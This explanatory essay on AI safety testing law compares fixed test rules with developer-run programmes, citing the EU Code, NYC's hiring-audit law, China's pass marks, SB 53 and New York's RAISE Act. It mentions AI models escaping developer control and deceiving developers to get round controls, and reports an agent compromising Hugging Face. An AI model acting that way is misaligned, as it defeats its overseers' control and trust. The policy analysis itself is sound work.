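# Fixed Rules and Developer-Run Programmes in AI Safety Testing Requirements

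## What a testing requirement can fix

AI safety testing requirements legally oblige companies that build AI systems to test them for dangerous abilities or tendencies, and usually to act on the results. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power used in training. A legislature can specify the test in the rule, or it can require the developer to design and run a testing programme and keep it open to inspection.

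Both approaches rely on safety evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do in order to judge whether it could cause serious harm. In a simple hacking evaluation, testers might build a small computer network with known security holes, give the model a command line and a goal, such as reading a file on a locked server, and let it try fifty times. They would then count the successes, read the transcripts to see where the model failed, and compare its score with that of human specialists. Other evaluations include question sets; "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave; and uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

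A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. Getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, software tools or extra training, is called elicitation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that elicitation can raise measured capabilities significantly. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to elicit its capabilities. Any testing rule has to deal with this problem.

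Developers run most evaluations themselves. They have the models first, including versions without safeguards. Schuett and colleagues observed that the relevant expertise "mostly sits inside AI companies", as does much of the information about how well safety measures work. Specialist firms such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, as does the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no regulation to enforce. Many frontier developers now publish their own safety framework, which states the risks they test for, the results that trigger action and the action they will take. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

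### The parts of a requirement

A testing requirement can specify the hazard, the method, the timing, the pass mark, the tester and the response to a bad result, but it seldom specifies all six. One example is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the testing rules for the most advanced models.

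The drafters fixed much of what signatories must assess. Every signatory must assess a list of named risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyber-attacks and loss of human control over a model, and must also search for risks not on the list. The drafters also fixed the main deadlines. A signatory must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and re-examine its framework at least every twelve months. For lighter tests during development, it chooses and justifies its own trigger points.

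The *Safety & Security Chapter* is much looser about method. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", suit the model and the risk, and include some open-ended probing for surprises. The chapter lists kinds of test only as examples. It does set a quality standard for results, which should be accurate within the test setting, carry over to behaviour outside it, and come out the same when someone else repeats the work.

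Each company sets its own pass mark, so no common score applies. It defines "risk tiers", which must be measurable, refer to what the model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It then explains why its use of those tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. The company's own staff evaluate the model, and independent outside evaluators must do so too. The outside evaluation is not required if the model is at least as safe as a reference model already judged safe, or if the company can find no qualified evaluator. The company's pre-release report must explain whether and how the outside evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model. After release, the company must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent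 evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

The required response to a bad result is fairly firm. A company that finds the risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. But the company itself decides whether the risk is unacceptable, using risk tiers that it wrote.

The effect of a testing requirement depends more on which parts of the test it leaves to the developer than on how many. A law could prescribe every prompt and still not determine which models can be released, if the developer chooses the pass mark. When the law sets a strict pass mark but leaves the method open, a developer can stay under the limit by running weak tests.

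### Means and ends, one step or the whole risk

Regulators of pipelines, food and chemicals have faced the same choice for decades, but the vocabulary for it is muddled. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, bring some order to the AI debate by borrowing a classification from *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee behind the report classified rules by whether they command an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they aim at a single step on the way to harm ("micro") or at the whole problem ("macro"). The examples in the table are the committee's.

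| | Means: do this | Ends: achieve this |
|---|---|---|
| **A single step** | Micro-means, or "prescriptive" rules: install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a defined interval | Micro-ends, or "performance-based" rules: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time |
| **The whole risk** | Macro-means, or "management-based" rules: analyse the threats; set up, run and revise a safety programme | Macro-ends, or "general duties" and liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

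A fixed rule is a legal requirement that itself states the test, its method, its timing or its pass mark, and it belongs in the top row. A prescribed test procedure is micro-means, a prescribed score is micro-ends, and many real rules contain both. Management-based regulation, at the bottom left, requires a firm to plan, carry out, document and revise its own risk controls. Applied to AI testing, it produces what can be called a controlled programme, in which the developer writes and runs the tests using a method, limits and records that an overseer has set or approved and can inspect. Coglianese and Crum call the top-row rules "guardrails" and the management-based ones "leashes", and they argue for leashes.

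The older labels can mislead. People use "performance-based" both for rules about a measured output and for rules about a management system, and complying with one is quite different from complying with the other. "Flexible" can mislead because, as the committee pointed out, a management-based rule is prescriptive in its own way. It lets a firm choose its valves but requires a risk analysis.

Disclosure rules are harder to classify. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) considers laws that would require developers to publish test results but not to reach any particular score. In the committee's view, such a rule is micro-means if its purpose is to inform customers, and macro-means if its purpose is to make the firm notice its own contribution to the problem and act on it. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework could serve either purpose, or both.

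### One requirement, written four ways

Suppose a government worries that a model could help someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon. It could write the requirement as a fixed protocol (the numbers in these drafts are invented):

> Before release, the developer must put each of the regulator's 400 questions on biological weapons ten times to a version of the model without refusal training, and send the regulator every transcript.

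An inspector can check nearly all of this, including whether the developer ran the right question set on the right version of the model, the right number of times and before the right date, and can rerun the questions if in doubt. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives ease of checking as the main attraction of micro-means rules and distance from the actual harm as their main drawback. A developer could comply fully by running a question set that no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. This draft also has no pass mark, so it produces evidence and leaves the decision to someone else.

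A fixed outcome would look different:

> No developer may release a model if untrained volunteers using it score more than 10 percentage points higher on the regulator's planning exercise than volunteers with only a search engine.

The developer may now meet the limit however it likes, by filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse or blocking certain requests. The inspector has one number to check, but that number depends on who the volunteers are, how many hours they get and how much help they have with prompting. If the regulator decides these things, the rule has largely turned back into a protocol, and if the developer decides them, the limit is only as strict as the developer's own test. The National Academies committee noted that even emissions limits can call for monitoring that is costly or not reliable enough to verify compliance. AI tests have a further problem, because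 a model's measured ability varies with the effort put into elicitation, while a chimney's emissions don't change with the inspector's effort.

The government could instead require a programme:

The developer must write, carry out and keep up to date a programme for testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The programme must state which tests the developer will run, when it will run them, which results require action and what that action will be. The developer must explain these choices, record every test and every change, and let the regulator inspect the records.

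Here the inspector has more documents to review and a harder job. The EU's Code (Samwald et al.), for example, requires a company to report all evaluation results that bear on the risk, how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. The company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. It must also keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

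An inspector can use such a file to see whether the programme has all its parts, whether the tests took place and whether the transcripts look like the work of a serious tester. But five samples are too few to confirm a score. If the graders had marked one answer in ten wrongly, five random samples would include none of the errors about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The right to ask for more samples is therefore more useful than the five samples themselves.

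Last comes the general principle:

> The developer must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of helping anyone to make a biological weapon.

This is a principle-based requirement, which states a general aim and leaves the means open. An inspector has no checklist to follow. Before any harm occurs, the inspector can ask what evidence the developer had and argue about whether a careful company would have released the model on that evidence. After a disaster, a court can ask the same thing with hindsight. The draft's one real strength is that it covers routes to harm that nobody had thought of when the law passed. But the National Academies committee doubted that penalties after the event are enough. Firms may believe that the accident will not happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what they can pay. The committee thought such penalties could be unacceptable as the only control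 on catastrophic harm.

### Keeping to the plan, and having a good plan

A required programme raises two separate questions for anyone who checks it: whether the developer did what it wrote down, and whether what it wrote down was any good. Homewood and colleagues separate "compliance reviews" from "adequacy reviews" on this line. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what its framework says. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptable. (They prefer "review" for checks against a company's voluntary commitments and keep "audit" for legal obligations, where the process tends to be more formal and the assurance higher.)

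A developer can easily comply with a framework that is inadequate. For example, a framework might require the developer to run its biology tests every six months and add safeguards once a model answers 80% of the questions correctly. If the developer tests its latest model on schedule, the model scores 74%, and the developer adds nothing, a compliance auditor would pass it. A biologist assessing adequacy might conclude that a model scoring 74% already gives real help to a novice, and that the trigger is too high. The reverse also happens, when a company has an excellent framework but skips the tests to meet a launch date.

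Audits and assessments also call for different people. An auditor can do much of the work using organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and system logs, and knows what to look for because the framework lists it. An assessor has to judge the hazard itself, on which experts may disagree. The EU's Code requires signatories to examine both whether their framework is adequate ("Framework adequacy") and whether they follow it ("Framework adherence"), but companies do this themselves, so it is neither an external audit nor an external assessment.

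Under a fixed protocol, someone still has to decide what testing is adequate. The regulator does this when it writes the test, and its decision then applies to every developer, whether or not it is correct.

### A scale, with several possible authors

The four drafts are points on a scale from abstract to specific, and a rule can fall between them. For model evaluations, Schuett and colleagues sketch a very abstract requirement that companies use adequate methods to test the properties of their systems. A somewhat more specific one would mention evaluations and red-teaming, name the types of capability to test, bring in independent third parties and require that results inform the decision to deploy. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing regime. All three require an action, so how specific a rule is doesn't determine whether it concerns means or ends. Schuett and colleagues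 also offer a method for choosing how specific a rule should be. They apply it to each requirement separately, since one law can be exact about reporting dates and vague about test design.

Mixtures are common for the same reason. Even Coglianese and Crum accept some prescriptive rules alongside a management system when the right action is obvious. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must give crisis hotline information when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

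A legislature can leave the detail to a regulator, and a regulator can leave it to a standards body, with the text usually growing more specific at each step. In the EU, the AI Act tells providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what this phrase means in practice. The Code supplies the process, and the developer's own framework supplies the tests and the tiers. According to CSET, developers who sign the Code gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will treat adherence to it as showing compliance with the Act. The Code itself, however, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

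A licensed verifier, a private body that government authorises to carry out audits or adequacy assessments, could also fill in detail if the law let it write the criteria it applies. Who writes the detail affects how quickly it can change. Legislation usually takes longest, and standards bodies can be slow when they need many parties to agree. A developer can rewrite its own framework in days, which is useful when the science changes but worrying when a launch is near. To address this, the EU makes signatories log how and why they changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

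There are three main positions on these choices. Supporters of fixed tests want government to write the evaluations and pass marks into the rules. Supporters of developer-run programmes want companies to design and run the testing, under an overseer who can inspect it. A third group cares most about who carries out or checks the testing, and would give one of those jobs to government examiners or licensed private bodies, whoever wrote the test. The three groups disagree about whether anyone can specify good tests in advance and how each approach has fared in other industries. They also disagree about whether an outsider can verify a developer's testing, what would make a programme auditable, and who should be held responsible when the testing fails.

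## The case for fixed tests

Supporters of fixed tests argue first that they make compliance easier to plan. A developer required to run 400 named questions before release can work out the cost, assign the job and know when it is finished. If the rule only required the developer to keep risk reasonable, it would have to pay lawyers and scientists to guess what a regulator or court would later consider reasonable. Large companies can afford that, but a firm of thirty people with no compliance staff may find it much cheaper to follow exact instructions, even long ones.

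A common test also lets outsiders compare results. Under the EU's Code, each company defines its own risk tiers, so two companies can both report that their models fall below the top tier and mean different things. A regulator that requires every company to use the same test can rank the models and set a minimum score.

Breaches of a fixed test are also easier to prove. A regulator needs experts to show that a developer's own testing was inadequate, and the developer will bring experts of its own. With a fixed test, the regulator only has to show that the developer ran 300 questions instead of 400, or ran them a week after release. Schuett and colleagues, who would begin with broad principles, concede that specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce.

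For frontier AI, the argument from motive probably matters most. A developer that writes its own test has a financial stake in the result and knows better than any outsider which questions its model will fail. Even an honest developer can choose the easier of two reasonable question sets, or spend a week on elicitation when a month would have found more. A regulator removes those choices if it writes the parts of the test that decide the result.

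In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, Daniel Castro (2023) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, advises lawmakers to "regulate performance, not process." Castro argues that performance metrics let consumers, businesses and government compare systems and set minimum requirements. Under this principle, the law should require a lender to validate that its credit-scoring model assesses risk accurately for every protected class of people, but should not tell it to train the model on diverse data. Castro also opposes exempting small firms, and would rather reduce the burden for everyone.

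This supports only half of the fixed-test position. Castro wants the law to address the result and let the firm decide how to achieve it, so he would probably dislike a rule that prescribed every prompt. He also thinks industry codes often work better than legislation because companies can update them faster.

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles rather than fixed rules because, in their view, regulators don't yet understand the risks well, many safety practices are new, and officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might want more rules now. They also expect regulation to become more rule-based over time, so much of their disagreement with supporters of fixed tests is about timing.

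### When detail is worth its cost

An exact test is expensive to write because someone has to study the hazard, build the questions, try them out and settle disputes with industry before anybody can use it. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is an economic analysis of when that expense is worthwhile. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides what it requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

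Rules usually take more work to create than standards but less work to use. Under a standard, each person has to work out what the law requires, and each adjudicator has to work it out again. Lawmakers write a law once, but the work of using it recurs with every case, so a rule makes most sense when many people often face the same situation.

Suppose an exact test costs $3 million more to write than a general duty, and saves $20,000 in advice and argument each time someone applies it. The test pays for itself after 150 uses. If the technology changes so fast that the regulator has to rewrite the test every year at the same cost, the test must be used 150 times a year to break even.

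A city with thousands of employers screening job applicants would easily reach that figure. Frontier AI might not, because there are few frontier developers and each releases few major models. On drafting cost alone, fixed tests look better suited to widely used AI products than to the few most advanced models. The calculation changes if each use of the rule saves far more than $20,000, as it would if the test stopped even one disastrous release.

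Kaplow's second point, that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, supports fixed rules here. Under a standard, a company may not learn what was required until after the harm. Kaplow's comparison also treats compliance costs as public knowledge, but AI developers know theirs much better than regulators do. A developer can exploit a vague duty by claiming that a harder test would have been impractical, and a fixed test leaves less room for that claim.

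People often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow treats this as a separate problem from the choice between rules and standards, because it often arises when a rule is too simple. If a biology question set doesn't test important practical laboratory skills, the regulator can add a practical exercise and still have a rule, although a longer and more expensive one.

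### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried applying a fixed calculation to commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 covers discrimination in hiring, not biological weapons, but the drafters had to make the same choices about method, timing and pass mark. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

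The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

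Implementing rules from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency that enforces the law, specify the arithmetic. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool moves forward. The auditor then calculates:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

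The auditor must do the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The city's own worked example shows why the combinations matter. Women have a ratio of 0.979 in it, and no racial group falls below 0.84. But the ratio for Native American women, compared with white men, is 0.789. An auditor free to choose the categories could have stopped before finding that. (The figure rests on 17 applicants, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to about 0.90.)

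Federal enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York's Local Law 144 does not make that ratio a pass mark, and DCWP guidance confirms that the law does not require employers to act on audit findings. An employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law.

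An employer that keeps using a tool despite bad audit figures might still break New York State's Human Rights Law. The state amended that law in December 2025 to recognise claims over practices with a discriminatory effect, even where nobody intended one. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out this legal risk. The published ratio could become evidence against the employer, which is a strong reason not to publish it.

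Even this one-line formula took the city time to write, which is the drafting burden Kaplow describes. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. DCWP then proposed one set of rules, held a hearing, proposed another set, held another hearing and issued the final version in April 2023. Enforcement began that July, some twenty months after the vote.

### How many employers complied

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

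Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

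In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although according to an industry report more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap again doesn't measure violations. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year.

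In the later study, 53% of the audits found had at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, where 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit reported 20 ratios, and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there would be a 56% chance of at least one low figure. The results also come from employers that chose to publish, so neither study can show how biased New York's hiring tools are in general.

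The audits were harder to compare than one would expect from a common test. By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because its denominator is the rate for the most selected group. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups' rates could be used as the denominator. Some audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the company that posted the report. Employers also posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which removed the earlier results.

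Missing data was an even bigger problem. In the study, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The city's worked example leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex and gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84, based on 170 selected out of 390. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate would be 170 out of 640 and the ratio would drop to about 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this worst case for real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same make-up as the known ones, the share was 28%.

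The most damaging criticism came from an official audit in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

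Six months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had acknowledged to the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill the gap and had received few complaints. The agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and technical skill, and a new commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). All the compliance figures above predate these changes.

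The record of Local Law 144 partly supports the claim that fixed rules make breaches easy to prove. The rules list what a report must contain, so the Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible breaches in documents that DCWP had already read. Nobody could do the same for employers that had published nothing, because the law largely let employers decide whether it covered them. A defender of fixed tests can fairly say that the law failed mostly where it was vague.

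That defence doesn't justify the formula itself. According to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the practical reason for choosing the impact ratio is that an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Because the ratio leaves out that information, equal ratios don't show that a tool judged people accurately or fairly.

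The version for scoring tools has its own weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that counting people above the median ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so both ratios are 1. If the twenty highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those twenty, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

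A test of the software can also miss what happens before and after it is used. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of the whole recruitment process at Barcelona's public employment service, using five years of decisions. The audit found disparities that the overall results had hidden. Local Law 144 does not require checks on the steps before and after the tool.

### China's pass marks

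China publishes fixed pass marks. Companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out how to do the assessment. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures in the table come from the 2024 document.

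| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
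| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The test bank must cover 31 listed risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Much of the standard therefore concerns political control of content, and a high score is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyber-attack. The last two rows are cleverly drafted because they stop a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Such a model would fail on the questions it should answer.

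The 2024 document fixes the number of questions and the passing score, but the company builds the question banks. A company that wants to pass can write easy questions within each category, so the pass mark is less strict than it looks. Officials can limit this by asking their own questions, and the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were doing so.

There is little public evidence of the effects. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so the requirements clearly did not close the market. Without failure rates or a comparison of models before and after the standard, the count cannot show whether the tests made any service safer.

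### The charge of box-ticking

Critics expect fixed rules to make companies focus on the checklist rather than the hazard. Schuett and colleagues list a "box-ticking attitude" among the weaknesses of specific rules, along with their tendency to go out of date. Castro replies that box-ticking is a problem with rules about process. A firm can follow every required procedure without achieving anything, but a rule about performance requires it to reach the goal.

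The reply is a good one when the regulator controls the measurement. In New York, where it doesn't, Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used invented test data, including some in which the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough applicants every group's ratio comes out close to 1, and those tools would have met a pass mark of 0.8. To stop this, the city would have to specify the data as well as the formula, for instance by requiring data from real applicants or a test set that it keeps itself. Even then, a manufacturer can build a product to recognise the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

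Defenders can also answer that box-ticking can happen without fixed rules. A company can fill in a risk-management plan of its own design just as mechanically, and an inspector will find that harder to spot because every company's plan is different. In New York, even a careless employer that followed the rules had to publish a table in a set form, with the number of applicants, the selection rates and the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate those tables, and in some the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside it.

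## The case for developer-run programmes

New York could write one formula for all its hiring tools because they do roughly the same job of sorting applicants. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI as a whole is less uniform. It includes film recommenders, cancer detectors, self-driving cars and chatbots that people use for research, coding and drafting. These systems also differ in design, training data and settings, and developers keep changing them. A regulator who writes one test for a whole industry has to assume that its products are fairly stable and go wrong in well-understood ways, which Coglianese and Crum think is not true of AI.

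Coglianese and Crum also point out that companies can obey a badly aimed rule and still do harm. A ban on feeding racial data into AI tools, for example, may not prevent discrimination, because a model can pick up much the same information from postcodes, and the ban could stop the developer from checking whether it has. Developers are better placed than officials to spot such problems because they know how they trained the system. Coglianese and Crum therefore want the law to require companies to look for hazards and control them, while someone outside the company monitors how they do so.

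Coglianese and Crum accept that the argument is weaker for narrow tools. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, should pass the same test as any other brakes. A hiring tool is closer to a narrow tool than to a general-purpose model, so a person could agree with them about general-purpose models and still want New York to keep its formula.

### Plan, do, check, act

The programme they recommend follows "plan-do-check-act", a cycle that manufacturers have long used for quality control. To plan, the company writes down what its system is for, how people use it and how it could fail or cause harm, and chooses procedures to deal with those failures. Its engineers then follow the procedures, which might include red-teaming during training. The company checks the results, including reports from users after release, changes the system or the procedures in response, and starts the cycle again.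 It keeps records throughout, and the law can let regulators or outside auditors see them, along with the data and details of training.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate the value of outside review with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but a regulator who thought of it could also have written a night-time test into a rule, so the example supports outside review better than it supports letting the company design the tests.

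The law can make the cycle more or less demanding. For a riskier system, or one with a bad record, Coglianese and Crum would consider more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or even a requirement that the regulator approve the company's plan. They expect some companies to "go through the motions" if nobody checks, so they consider some form of auditing necessary. They also cite studies linking planning requirements to reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, though food plants know much more clearly than AI developers what they are trying to prevent.

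### When a programme should beat a fixed rule

Coglianese had worked out the general theory two decades earlier with David Lazer. Their *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compared this approach with rules that prescribe a method and rules that prescribe a result, using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

In their account, the choice depends mainly on how much the firms differ and how easily the regulator can measure the result. If firms are much alike, the regulator can prescribe one method for all of them. If the regulator can measure the result, it can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation has the advantage when firms differ and the result is hard to measure. For instance, a cannery and a juice plant can contaminate food in different ways, and an inspector cannot test every tin and bottle for bacteria.

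Frontier AI clearly meets the measurement condition. Governments want to prevent rare disasters, so they can't judge a developer by counting the disasters it caused last year. They have to rely on test scores, which rise with the effort testers put into elicitation.

It is less clear that frontier developers differ enough from one another to support this case. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Most of them train large general-purpose models by broadly similar methods, and a regulator could ask all of them the same questions about biological weapons. Coglianese and Crum mostly describe variety across the whole economy. For frontier models, their case depends more on how fast the models change and how many uses each one has.

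Coglianese and Lazer also warned that management-based regulation complicates the regulator's work. Officials have to get involved at several stages of production, and people disagree about what counts as good management.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turns part of this cycle into law. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

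The Act is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers three routes to such a disaster:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
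- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must first write and publish a safety framework, then follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests models against them, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from its internal use of a model. The Act does not name any tests or set any thresholds. Because the framework only has to describe the company's approach, a company that seldom used outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

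The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Under that wording, the company could raise a threshold, release a model under it and explain the change a few weeks later.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. In this report, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Summaries are much less detailed than the results and sample answers that the EU's Code requires. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

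Finally, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a break-in, reported in July 2026, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an AI development platform. If such a break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would count as an incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

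SB 53's main achievement is to give a company's own promises legal force, since the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its framework. But this also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut back those promises. If a company commits to six weeks of elicitation, stopping after four breaks the law, but it probably wouldn't if the company had committed only to "appropriate" elicitation.

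### What New York changes

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's SB 53. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies SB 53's definitions, its ten subjects and its transparency report almost word for word.

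A few of the changes matter for testing. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives the state better grounds for rejecting a vague one. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. They may still propose their own schedule for reporting on internal use, but officials must agree to it.

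The biggest difference is a new office, which the large developers will pay for, within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers things such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so filing it is closer to registration than to approval of a model.

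New York's office can also write regulations, including additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could demand fuller accounts of how developers test without a new statute. It probably could not prescribe a test or a pass mark, because the additional requirements mentioned in New York's Act all concern information. California's legislature was more cautious. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of that state's Act let the attorney general revise its definitions, while the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend revisions to the legislature.

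### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not contain a fixed test, despite its reference to standardised protocols.

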